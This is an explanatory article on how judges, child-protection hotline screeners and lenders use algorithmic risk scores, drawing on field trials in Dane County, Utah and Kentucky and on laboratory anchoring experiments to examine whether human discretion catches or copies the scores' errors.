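# How judges, child-welfare workers and loan officers respond to algorithmic risk scores

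## Risk scores, the people who see them, and what it means to copy an error

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded facts, that ranks people by the predicted chance of a bad outcome. Many American courts use risk scores when they decide whom to release before trial. Some child-protection agencies use them to choose which reports to investigate, and lenders use them to decide who gets credit. In the settings covered here, a judge, hotline worker or loan officer reads the score alongside other material and makes the decision.

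The score often comes with a recommendation, an action such as "release" or "investigate" assigned to a range of scores. The recommendation reflects a policy choice as well as a prediction. A statistical model can estimate the chance that someone will miss a court date, but an official has to choose the cutoff, the score at which the recommendation changes from release to bail. Discretion is the decision-maker's authority to depart from the recommendation. A common argument for discretion is that a person will catch the score's errors, but how plausible that is depends a good deal on what the person can see.

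### A bail hearing

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first appearance hearing either releases the arrested person on a signature bond, a promise to return with no money down, or requires cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomized trial that ran there from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court employees searched online records and calculated scores for every case, but they gave the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal-history facts behind them.

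The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes added how long the person had lived in the area, where they worked and whether they had family nearby, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or the person's record. Information of this kind, which the decision-maker knows but the tool does not use, is called private information. The researchers then tracked pretrial misconduct, meaning a failure to appear in court or a new arrest while released before trial.

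Judges have less information in the four Utah counties that Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied in *Triage Score*. They make the first bail decision from a paper file, with no hearing and nobody speaking for either side. The file holds the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever the judge finds in an online record search and, in cases assigned to receive one, the risk score.

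Both trials used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation Arnold Ventures paid to develop and dozens of US jurisdictions now give to judges. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the project that supports those jurisdictions, lists the nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, any pending charge, prior misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, recent and older failures to appear, and any past sentence to incarceration. Race and gender are not inputs. Each factor earns points, and the totals become two 1-to-6 scores, one for failure to appear and one for new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent arrest.

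A separate grid then turns the scores into recommendations. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, a 2022 study of how judges respond to explanations of the PSA, describes the grid as coloured from green for the least restrictive release conditions to red for the most restrictive. Each jurisdiction draws up its own grid, so defendants with identical scores can receive different recommendations in neighbouring counties.

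COMPAS, the other well-known criminal-justice tool, is a commercial product of equivant (formerly Northpointe). It gives scores from 1 to 10, scaled to a local population, for general and for violent reoffending. The number of inputs is disputed. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe a model based on 137 questionnaire variables, while equivant says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that there are six risk inputs and that most of the 137 variables measure a person's needs. The two accounts may be closer than they look. By Rudin and colleagues' own tally, the two scores use age, age at first arrest and five subscales, but those subscales draw on 40 questionnaire items, which still leaves many places where a typing mistake could occur.

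### A call to the child-abuse hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016. State law requires the county to send allegations of abuse or severe neglect for investigation within 24 hours. These made up 17% of its reports in 2015. For the rest, a call screener and a supervisor decide together whether to screen in the report (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without one). They screened out 52% of these discretionary reports between April 2010 and May 2016, according to *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of papers from the county's Department of Human Services (DHS).

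The screener takes down the allegation, checks it against official records, adds other members of the household, and then runs the tool, which returns a score from 1 to 20. The tool draws on child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, behavioral-health and birth records, according to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the developers' report on the version that the county launched in December 2018. The developers trained the model to predict whether a court would order the child's removal from home within two years.

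The scale is easy to misread. Each step holds five percent of the cases in the development data, so a score of 20 means a case is in the top five percent, but it doesn't directly measure the size of the risk. ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool, points out that fewer than half of the children with the top score are removed. The screener also gets one result for the whole household, the score of its highest-scoring child. In a hypothetical example from the audit, a call concerns a 5-year-old who scores 5 and whose siblings, aged 10 and 15, score 10 and 18. The family is labeled high risk because of the 15-year-old's score, although the call was about the 5-year-old.

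Only scores at the two ends of the scale come with a recommendation. As of April 2024, Allegheny County DHS's software defaulted to investigation when the score was 18 or more and the household had a child under 16, and to closing the report when the score was 12 or less and every child was at least 7. In those cases the screener sees a label instead of the number. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. Five years earlier, the low-risk default applied only to scores below 11 where every child was at least 12, so the county has changed its cutoff as a matter of policy.

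Investigators never see the score. The county later records whether anyone reports the child again and whether a court orders a removal. Of the children reported between March 2010 and April 2014, 13% of those screened in and 5% of those screened out went into placement within two years.

### A loan application

A lender considering an application typically buys a credit score, most often a FICO score in the United States. The score is based on the applicant's credit report, in which lenders have recorded each account's type, opening date, limit, balance and payment history. Payment history carries the most weight, at around 35% of the score. Some applicants have no score because the formula needs at least one account that has been open for six months and at least one that a lender has reported on in the past six months, according to FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring*.

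FICO scores mostly fall between 300 and 850, and here a high number means low risk. The lender receives each score with the main reasons for it. FICO sets no minimum for approval, so each lender chooses its own cutoff. According to myFICO, the company's consumer site, a loan officer who makes the final decision may also consider income, time in the current job and the kind of credit requested, none of which enters the score. The predicted outcome is a serious missed payment, usually defined as a bill at least 90 days late within the next 24 months, according to the consumer guide *What Makes Up Your Credit Score*.

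Nobody can observe whether an applicant who never got a loan would have repaid it, or how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

### How well the scores predict

The usual measure of how well a risk score ranks people is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to have the bad outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

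*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies, available by December 2018, of six pretrial tools and judged the results typically good to excellent. The AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a survey of research on judges and algorithms. The vendor of COMPAS cites an AUC of about 0.70. At that level, the tool wrongly orders about three in ten pairs of one person who reoffends and one who doesn't. The developers of the 2018 version of the AFST measured an AUC of 0.76 overall, 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others.

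Local results can be worse. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) found that the PSA's score for missed court dates had poor validity there and its score for new arrests had fair validity. Both scores predicted less well for Native American people than for white people.

A tool with a respectable AUC can also produce "high risk" labels that are usually wrong. AUC measures how well the tool ranks people and does not change as the outcome becomes rarer, but the share of high-risk labels that are correct falls. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, gives approximate figures for a tool with an AUC of 0.70. If half of all people have the outcome, about 70% of those labelled high risk will have it. If one in ten does, about 25% of those labelled will, and if 3% do, about 10% will. In the early data from Dane County,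 slightly under 30% of defendants had any new arrest or citation, and only about 6% had one for a violent offence. A violence flag of ordinary quality would therefore be wrong for most of the people flagged, even if every input were entered correctly.

### Agreement and influence

Adherence is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation, whatever the reason. An override is a decision that differs from the recommendation. A harsh override is more severe than the recommendation, and a lenient one is less severe. Anyone with the case records can measure adherence and count overrides.

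Three other terms describe a decision-maker's thinking, which counting does not reveal. Anchoring is the movement of a person's judgment toward a number they have been shown. This improves the judgment when the number is a good estimate. Automation bias is following a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is discounting the output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment.

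High adherence does not by itself show anchoring, because a judge and a formula that both give weight to a long criminal record will often agree without either influencing the other. The Dane County trial allows a direct check because the researchers computed the recommendation even when the judge never saw it. Based on the figures in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when it was hidden and 75.5% when it was shown. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), but someone who saw only the 75.5% figure might conclude that the judge deferred to the tool in three out of four cases.

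Judges in Utah were much harsher than the recommendations. The trial's figures imply that their decisions matched the recommendations in only about 42% of cases when they could not see them and 48% when they could. Agreement was far lower than in Dane County, but showing judges the recommendation changed it by about the same amount.

Even a randomized comparison shows only the net change in decisions across many cases. Researchers usually cannot tell whether the PSA changed a judge's decision about a single defendant, because when a judge has seen the score and agrees with it, nobody observes what that judge would have decided without it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) raises this difficulty about the same Wisconsin data.

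A person copies an error when they make a wrong decision that matches a wrong score and that they would not have made without seeing the score. If a judge jails a harmless defendant who was rated high-risk, but would have done so without the score, the decision and the score are both wrong, but the judge has not copied the error. A person corrects an error when they make the right decision despite a wrong score.

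### Three ways for a score to be wrong

**Miscalculation.** The tool can produce a score that does not follow from the true facts, because someone mistyped a record, two databases failed to join properly or the software had a fault. A software fault put wrong AFST scores in front of Allegheny's screeners during the tool's first year. Reviewers are more likely to notice this kind of error than any other, provided they can see the inputs. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibit scoring by hand, to avoid human slips, and require every report to show the person's result on each of the nine factors. A judge who reads "prior violent conviction: yes" above a record with no such conviction can see the discrepancy.

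The same check is close to impossible with COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues found many people in Broward County, Florida, with long criminal histories and low scores, but because the formula is secret, they could not determine whether these were data errors, calculation errors or no errors at all. The AFST is hard to check because the 2018 model puts weights on 126 variables. Transparency gives reviewers a chance to catch errors but doesn't ensure that they will. Rudin and colleagues also mention a wrong score from an openly published system that led to the release of a man who then committed a murder while on bail.

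A **misprediction** occurs when the tool processes accurate facts as designed but the outcome differs from the prediction. This happens often with AUCs around 0.7. Calling the score wrong is a little odd, since a 25% chance of rearrest is compatible with either outcome. The score can be called wrong only relative to a cutoff, for example when it falls on the side that goes with detention but the person would have returned to court and not been rearrested.

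A reviewer cannot know that a prediction is wrong when reviewing it, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. At most, the reviewer can improve the odds of being right by using private information, such as the fact that the defendant started a job last week. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish informative facts that a tool lacks, such as expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo, from noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. Judges can find the two hard to tell apart. A judge who overrides a score because a defendant seemed sincere may be correcting a misprediction or making a new mistake, and will seldom find out which.

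A tool can predict an outcome well even when that outcome is a poor stand-in for what people care about. Judges want to know about crime, but the data contain arrests. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) stresses that two people equally likely to commit another offence may have different chances of arrest, for instance if police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another. It also matters which arrests are counted. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) gives the example of someone who is unlikely to commit a violent crime but quite likely to be arrested for drug possession. A score trained on all arrests will rate that person as dangerous.

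Adding information to a risk score can make it less accurate. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, fitted models to real arrest records and tested them on simulated "true" offending. Under some plausible assumptions about how arrest relates to crime, the models predicted offending better without neighbourhood than with it. A score may also be tracking something cruder than its label suggests. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), COMPAS scores distinguished people who were rearrested from those who were not with an AUC of 0.70, and young people from older people with an AUC of 0.69.

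Child protection has the same problem. The county's public page describes the AFST score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years", but the developers trained it on court-ordered removals, which are decisions of the child-welfare system itself. They acknowledged that the tool might be predicting the system's response, and checked its scores against hospital records. Children in high-risk referrals had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for injury, which suggests that the score picks up real danger. The link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for others (1.89). The developers also ran a placebo test on cancer, which maltreatment should not cause. They found no clear link overall, but did find one among non-Black children, with an odds ratio of 1.68. The score seems to capture some harm along with other things.

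Bail scores also fit poorly with the decision they inform, because they estimate what will happen if the judge does not intervene, while the judge needs to know what intervening would change. In the Utah study, Imai and colleagues separate defendants whom cash bail would stop from offending from those who would offend either way. Both groups are high risk if released without bail, so a score does not distinguish them, though bail prevents crime only in the first. The researchers also allow for defendants who would offend only if the judge imposed bail, and a score that predicts behaviour without bail would rate them as low risk.

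Someone reading one file is unlikely to notice that a risk score predicts the wrong outcome, such as arrests instead of crimes. A judge may know that arrests depend on where police patrol, and may discount a record full of possession charges. But nothing on the printout is false, and the court's later data will not expose the problem because those data are also arrests.

### A thousand invented cases

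Suppose a decision-maker handles 1,000 hypothetical cases, each with two options, and we know the right answer to every one. The score is wrong in 200 cases and right in 800. Working alone, the person errs in 60 of the 200 and 200 of the 800. Shown the score, the same person errs in 110 of the 200 and 100 of the 800.

| | Errors where the score is wrong (200 cases) | Errors where the score is right (800 cases) | All errors | Decisions that match the score |
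|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person without the score | 60 | 200 | 260 | 660 |
| Person shown the score | 110 | 100 | 210 | 810 |
| Score followed every time | 200 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |

Total errors fall from 260 to 210, so 50 fewer people are judged wrongly. But the errors that the person shares with the score rise from 60 to 110, so at least 50 of them are copied. Without the score, the person got 140 of the 200 hard cases right, and with it only 90. Moving toward the score improved the person's overall accuracy because it helped in cases where the score was right, but it also made the person less likely to correct the score when it was wrong.

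Most of the figures an agency would normally collect don't show this. Adherence rises from 66% to 81%, which is consistent with both sensible learning and automation bias. The overrides even appear to improve. Without seeing the score, the person disagreed with it 340 times and was right in 41% of those cases. After seeing it, the same person disagreed 190 times and was right in 47%. The reviewer now catches 50 fewer of the score's mistakes, though a supervisor might take the higher percentage as a sign of better judgment. Following the score in every case would have produced 200 errors, slightly fewer than the person and the score produced together.

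Showing the score is worthwhile if the aim is fewer mistakes on an ordinary day, but it may not be if the person is there as a safeguard against the score going wrong. Suppose a software fault doubles the number of wrong scores to 400, and the person still errs in 55% of cases where the score is wrong and 12.5% where it is right. They would then make 295 errors with the score in view, compared with 260 for a person who never looked at it.

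## What vignette and laboratory experiments show about anchoring on a score

Well before most courts had risk scores, psychologists had shown that seeing a number can shift a judge's decision. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making*, a review, describes an experiment in which judges read about a serious personal injury suit and decided only how much compensation to award. Half of them first ruled on a defence motion to dismiss the case because it fell short of the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. The motion contained no information about the injury. Judges who ruled on it awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among judges who never saw it.

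A number can influence a sentence even when it has nothing to do with the case. In a 2006 experiment, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter in a written case. Those who rolled low numbers gave five months on average, and those who rolled high numbers gave eight.

Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, pooled the experiments on legal decisions. They warned that anchoring might make rulings biased or erratic, but found signs that its strength varies with the setting. *The debiasing paradox*, a comparison of Chinese and American courts, cites their analysis as evidence that relevant numbers move legal decision-makers more than irrelevant ones. Across all fields, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports an average gap of 0.825 standard deviations between the answers of people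 shown a high number and those shown a low one. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the high group would give a larger answer than a random person from the low group about 72% of the time. Results differ a great deal between experiments, and the effect shrinks or vanishes for numbers that people see only incidentally.

A risk score carries information, unlike a dice roll, so decision-makers are often right to adjust their judgments toward it. The dice result suggests that part of a score's influence may have nothing to do with its quality, but it can't show how large that part is. Researchers need cases with known outcomes and real or realistic scores to measure it.

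### Answering before the score, or with the score in view

Experimenters can ask for a judgment before and after showing the score, or they can show the score with the case from the start. Asking first records how the person judges the case without the score, which courtroom data lack. The researcher can then see whether each change improved the judgment. But people who have just given an answer may defend it, or may change it because they think the experimenter wants them to.

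Showing the score from the start is closer to court practice, where the judge usually gets it with the rest of the file. But the researcher needs another randomly chosen group to judge the same cases without the score. As in the Dane County trial, the researcher learns only the average difference between decisions made with and without the score.

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) gave 103 American crowdworkers, most of whom reported having served on a jury, short descriptions of the same 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description listed sex, age, charge and prior record. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They then read a computer program's yes-or-no prediction, with a note that the program is right 68% of the time, and answered again. The researchers used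 their own model because they could not tell exactly what a COMPAS score predicts.

Participants changed their answer in 390 of 5,150 cases (7.6%). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite this result (as 7%) among the evidence that algorithmic advice has a modest effect. However, participants already agreed with the program in 71.7% of cases, so its advice gave them no reason to change their answer. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to the program's answer 340 times (23%). In the other 50 changes, they switched away from an answer that matched the program's.

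Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still well short of the program's 68%. The answers were yes or no, so every change either corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong. The accuracy figures imply roughly 230 corrections and 160 new errors. At most 50 of the new errors came from moving away from the program's advice, so at least about 110 came from following it when it was wrong.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also report that advice to predict no new crime had more effect than advice to predict one, with switching rates of 8.45% and 5.7%. This may be because participants had more opportunities to switch to "no", having disagreed with the program's "no" 1,149 times and with its "yes" only 309 times. Disagreement fell by 18% after a "no" and by 26% after a "yes", so the harsher advice was, if anything, more persuasive when participants had disagreed with it.

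In follow-up studies with 20 people per condition, telling participants the true outcome after every case did not make them more responsive to the advice, and neither did paying them for accuracy. They became more responsive when the researchers paid them to follow the advice.

### How far people move

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had 554 crowdworkers estimate the chance that felony defendants would miss court or be arrested if released before trial, in steps of ten percentage points. The experiment ran in June 2018, and each participant judged 25 defendants from a pool of 500 whose cases dated from 1990 to 2009. Some participants, chosen at random, saw a model's prediction for each defendant before making their own estimate. The model had an AUC of 0.67, about as good as the tools that courts use.

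They measured influence as the distance that the average estimate moved, divided by the distance to the score:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate without the score, t is the average estimate with it, and r is the score. If the average estimate is 50% without the score and 38% with a score of 30%, the influence is 0.6. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment.

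Moving toward the score improved participants' estimates. On a measure of 1 minus the squared error, where 1 is perfect, people without the score averaged 0.756, people with it 0.786 and the score alone 0.807. The false positive rate was 17.7% without the score, 14.8% with it and 10.1% for the score alone. On average, participants would have done better to move further toward the score. They were also poor at judging when to do so. The more confident ones performed worse, and participants' ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw. Each participant saw only 25 defendants, so some of the variation in the score's accuracy was luck.

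An influence of 0.61 seems inconsistent with answers that changed in 7.6% of cases. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) explains much of the gap, because the study collected both percentages and yes-or-no answers and varied when the score appeared. Its 531 crowdworkers estimated the chance that each of 40 people sentenced in Pennsylvania had a new arrest within three years, then predicted whether one occurred. For 25 of the 40, about half the participants saw the score with the description, and the rest answered before seeing it and could then revise.

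Participants who answered before seeing the score began an average of 18.8 percentage points from it and ended 13.3 points away. Those who saw the score at once ended 16.1 points away. The researchers had expected the opposite, that seeing the score at the outset would keep people closer to it. They conclude that participants did not anchor, meaning that seeing the score early did not pull answers closer to it than seeing it later did. Participants did anchor in the broader sense of moving toward a number, since those who answered first moved 37% of the way to the score on average.

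The score had little effect on participants' yes-or-no predictions. They changed 10.2% of them, and agreement with the score's implied prediction rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%. This is partly because people don't convert percentages into predictions consistently. In about a quarter of the cases where participants put the chance of arrest below 50%, they still predicted an arrest. A researcher who recorded only the percentages would have reported a strong influence and missed how little the predictions changed.

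The same gap between estimates of risk and decisions probably exists in court. A judge chooses between releasing someone and requiring bail, so a score could change the judge's estimate of the risk in many cases but the decision in only a few. The 5.6-percentage-point effect on agreement in Dane County is therefore compatible with a much larger effect on what judges believed.

It remains unclear whether people are more accurate when they answer before seeing the score. In a separate 2019 experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen found that they were. Fogliato and colleagues found accuracy of 57.6% among people who answered first and 57.4% among those who saw the score at once.

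### When researchers alter the score

Real risk scores are right more often than not, so when participants in an experiment follow one, they may be learning from it sensibly or copying it blindly. Vaccaro and Waldo separated the two in 2019, in one of the earlier anchoring studies that Fogliato and colleagues discuss. Their first experiment used 225 crowdworkers and 40 Broward County defendants. Participants who saw the real COMPAS scores predicted reoffending with 51.0% accuracy, compared with 54.2% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. COMPAS itself was 65% accurate. Adding a written warning about possible racial bias, modelled on one that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires, made no significant difference either.

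They then showed new participants the same defendants with false scores. One group saw each COMPAS score lowered by three points and the other saw it raised by three, within the limits of the scale. The low group's own ratings averaged 3.88 out of ten and the high group's averaged 5.96. The two false scores for each defendant were at most six points apart, so ratings shifted by at least a third of the gap between them. On the researchers' own index, the shift averaged 57% across the 40 defendants.

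This is the clearest laboratory evidence that errors in a score pass into human judgment. Participants could see the defendant's age, charge and record, so they could in principle have noticed when a score looked too low, but on the whole they did not correct for it. The result has two limitations. First, participants gave their ratings on the same kind of scale as the score, which made repeating the number the easiest response, and a two-point shift in a rating need not change a yes-or-no prediction. Second, they had no particular reason to doubt the score, whereas a judge may have learned from experience that the court's records are unreliable.

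### Whether people follow the score equally for everyone

In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment with 554 participants, scores lower than a participant's unaided estimate had about the same influence for Black and white defendants (0.61 for one group and 0.60 for the other). Scores higher than the unaided estimate had more influence when the defendant was Black (0.68) than when the defendant was white (0.54). The practical effect was small: these higher scores raised estimated risk by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and that difference could be chance (p = 0.076).

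Participants went above the score for 30.0% of Black defendants and 22.0% of white defendants. Once the researchers accounted for the criminal record and other details, race no longer predicted these departures. Participants were adding risk for prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates, all of which the score had already counted, and Black defendants in the data had more of them. A reviewer who counts the record twice in this way can widen a racial gap without responding to race.

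Fogliato and colleagues looked for the racial difference in the score's influence and did not find it. Their result weakens the original finding less than it might seem, because they had set a significance threshold of p < 0.001 in advance, which the original finding (p = 0.02) would also have missed. Their model also used race as an input, while the earlier one did not. The evidence that lay participants follow scores differently depending on race is suggestive, and it comes mainly from one research team.

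### When the score changes how much risk matters

All these experiments concern predictions. A bail decision also depends on how much risk the judge thinks is worth accepting to keep a defendant free, and a score might change that too. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this in May 2020 with 2,140 crowdworkers. About half dealt with pretrial release and half with government home-improvement loans, where the lender must weigh the risk of default against the aim of helping people on low incomes.

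Within each setting, the researchers randomly varied whether people saw a risk score and whether they estimated risks or made decisions. The score was a percentage with no recommendation. If a score only corrects people's beliefs about risk, two applicants whom people think equally risky should be equally likely to be refused, whether or not people saw a score. To test this, the researchers compared decisions at equal levels of perceived risk.

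For loans, seeing the score lowered people's average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made their estimates more accurate, but the refusal rate barely changed, going from 22.1% to 23.1%. When people put an applicant's risk at 30%, their chance of refusing the loan was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. In a simulation, better estimates alone would have lowered the refusal rate to 14.9%.

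In the pretrial setting, seeing a score made participants' decisions more sensitive to risk. They were less likely to detain defendants they thought low-risk (by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30%) and more likely to detain those they thought high-risk (by 8.7 points at 60%). Overall detention fell slightly, but in the simulation the change in how participants weighed risk widened the detention gap between Black and white defendants by 1.9 points. Participants seemed unaware of these changes, and those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

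The strength of this evidence depends on how perceived risk was measured. Green and Chen used the average estimate from the people who made predictions, because asking decision-makers for their own estimates would have made them think about risk. That average is probably a better guide to an individual's beliefs when everyone has seen the same score, since their estimates then cluster together. Decisions would therefore look more responsive to risk even if people cared about it no more than before, which could explain some of the pretrial result.

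The loan result is harder to explain that way, because refusals rose at every level of perceived risk. But the percentages people gave may not reliably measure how risky they thought an applicant was. People who say "38%" without a score and "24%" with one may have roughly the same moderate risk in mind, and the score may only have taught them which numbers are normal. The researchers concluded that their data rule out the possibility that the score merely made people more confident in their estimates, but that is a separate concern from what the percentages mean to a layperson.

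### Are paid volunteers a fair stand-in for judges?

About 900 of the 1,438 crowdworkers who tried the Pennsylvania task failed an attention check, and those who passed took a median of ten seconds per judgment. Their answers did not affect whether anyone went to jail. Participants in these experiments also make a forecast instead of a legal decision, and the two can differ. In the Pennsylvania sentencing data, Fogliato and colleagues found that judges incarcerated 68% of people charged with drug felonies and 21% of those charged with drug misdemeanours, although the two groups were rearrested at nearly the same rates, 47% and 45%. The judges were punishing the seriousness of the offence, which risk scores do not measure.

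Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend using laypeople because judges differ in their experience with such tools and in local attitudes to bail. This is a good reason not to compare judges from different courts, but a weaker reason to exclude judges altogether. Random assignment within a group of judges would balance those differences, as it would for other participants.

Expertise offers little protection against anchoring. *The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which trial judges relied on the same mental shortcuts as other people. In a 1987 experiment by Northcraft and Neale, property agents and business students toured a house and valued it after seeing either a high or a low asking price. The agents' valuations moved by 41% of the gap between the two prices, and the students' by 48%. Green and Chen add that finance professionals show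 some of these biases more strongly than laypeople do.

Unlike those experiments, *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) used a risk score. It tested 340 judges with sentencing experience. Each judge read one of four versions of a case and chose probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively affluent or relatively poor and whether the file included risk assessment information. That information made incarceration less likely for the affluent defendant and more likely for the poor one.

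The researchers suggest that judges may see poverty as a reason for mercy when thinking about blame but as a sign of danger when thinking about future crime, and that the risk assessment may have turned their attention from blame to danger. This resembles the shift that Green and Chen looked for in laypeople, but they point out that an experiment that records only decisions can't show whether the judges gave risk more weight or came to think the poor defendant was riskier.

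The size of the effect is also uncertain. If the judges were divided evenly, about 85 read each version. With groups that small, the two opposite shifts would have to total around 20 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance, which is several times the effect on agreement in the Dane County trial. Small experiments that detect an effect tend to overstate its size, and every judge in this one responded to a single invented case.

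Field studies offer little evidence that judges defer heavily to scores. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had modest effects at most on real pretrial and sentencing decisions, and note that the influence of sentencing recommendations in Virginia's courts faded over time. Laboratory experiments are probably a better guide to how people make mistakes with a score, for example by counting a criminal record twice, than to how often judges do so.

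The lay experiments provide very little evidence about whether discretion corrects a score's errors. Participants saw a few lines drawn mostly from the same records as the score, and almost none of the private information a judge would have. They also didn't have to read the irrelevant details that fill a real file. With so little extra information, they had little chance of outperforming the score, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about a judge who knows something the score doesn't reflect.

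## How recommendations attached to a score change bail decisions

Most of the volunteers in those experiments saw a prediction without a recommendation. Courts usually give judges both and tend to introduce them together, so when decisions change, researchers can't tell which one caused the change. Kentucky, however, introduced them separately. The state had used risk scores since the 1970s, and in June 2011 its legislature began recommending how judges should act on them.

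### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky judges usually make the first bail decision by phone. An officer from the state's pretrial agency interviews the arrested person, calculates a risk score and calls a judge within 24 hours of booking. The defendant isn't on the call. The judge hears the charges, the police account of the incident and a few details about the defendant, then decides within minutes.

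In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when officers used one unchanged scoring sheet. It had 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. A case already pending at the time of arrest added 7 points, a past conviction for escape added 3, and having no verified local address added 2. Officers converted the total into a level (low for 0 to 5, moderate for 6 to 13, high for 14 or more) and told the judge only the level.

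Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after the state's jail and prison population had grown sharply for a decade. It recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. It also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, but did not change how officers calculated the score. A judge could still set money bail by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk."

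About 90% of cases fell below the cutoff of 14 points, but before the law judges had granted no-money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 points would have matched the judges' earlier practice. The predicted risk was the same under either cutoff, so the choice of 14 over 4 reflected how much pretrial detention the legislature was willing to accept.

### More lenient bail, but few extra releases

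Before the recommendations were introduced, 63% of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released pending trial. The recommendation was to release these defendants without requiring money, so if judges had always followed it, the share would have risen by 37 percentage points, to 100%, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). It rose by 4 points, to 67%.

Judges varied widely in how often they followed the recommendation. The median judge granted no-money bail to 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70%, and others almost never did. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* describes a similar spread. When the recommendation was release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time.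 When judges departed from the recommendation, they often gave more weight to criminal history and the grade of the charge than the tool did. Green and Chen's volunteers similarly raised their risk estimates for prior arrests that the score had already counted.

The early gains in Kentucky also faded. According to The Intercept (2020), Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the law found that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. The overall release rate fell below its pre-reform level within a couple of years.

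Judges' habits may not explain all of that decline. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, so some of the people who were easiest to release were probably never jailed. Kentucky also replaced its scoring sheet with the PSA in July 2013, so the later years involve a different tool.

No-money bail can rise by 13 points while release rises by only 4 because some people given money bail can pay it and go home. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, whom police arrested in Fayette County in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. A judge set bail at $7,500. White spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay, whereas someone with enough savings would have gone home.

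Before the law, judges granted no-money bail to about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, yet 63% were released. About half of those released must therefore have paid bail or had a judge ease it later. In Kentucky, if a defendant hasn't posted bail after 24 hours, the pretrial officer tells the court, and the judge can change the terms. Waiving a small bail that the defendant's family would have paid raises the no-money rate without raising the release rate.

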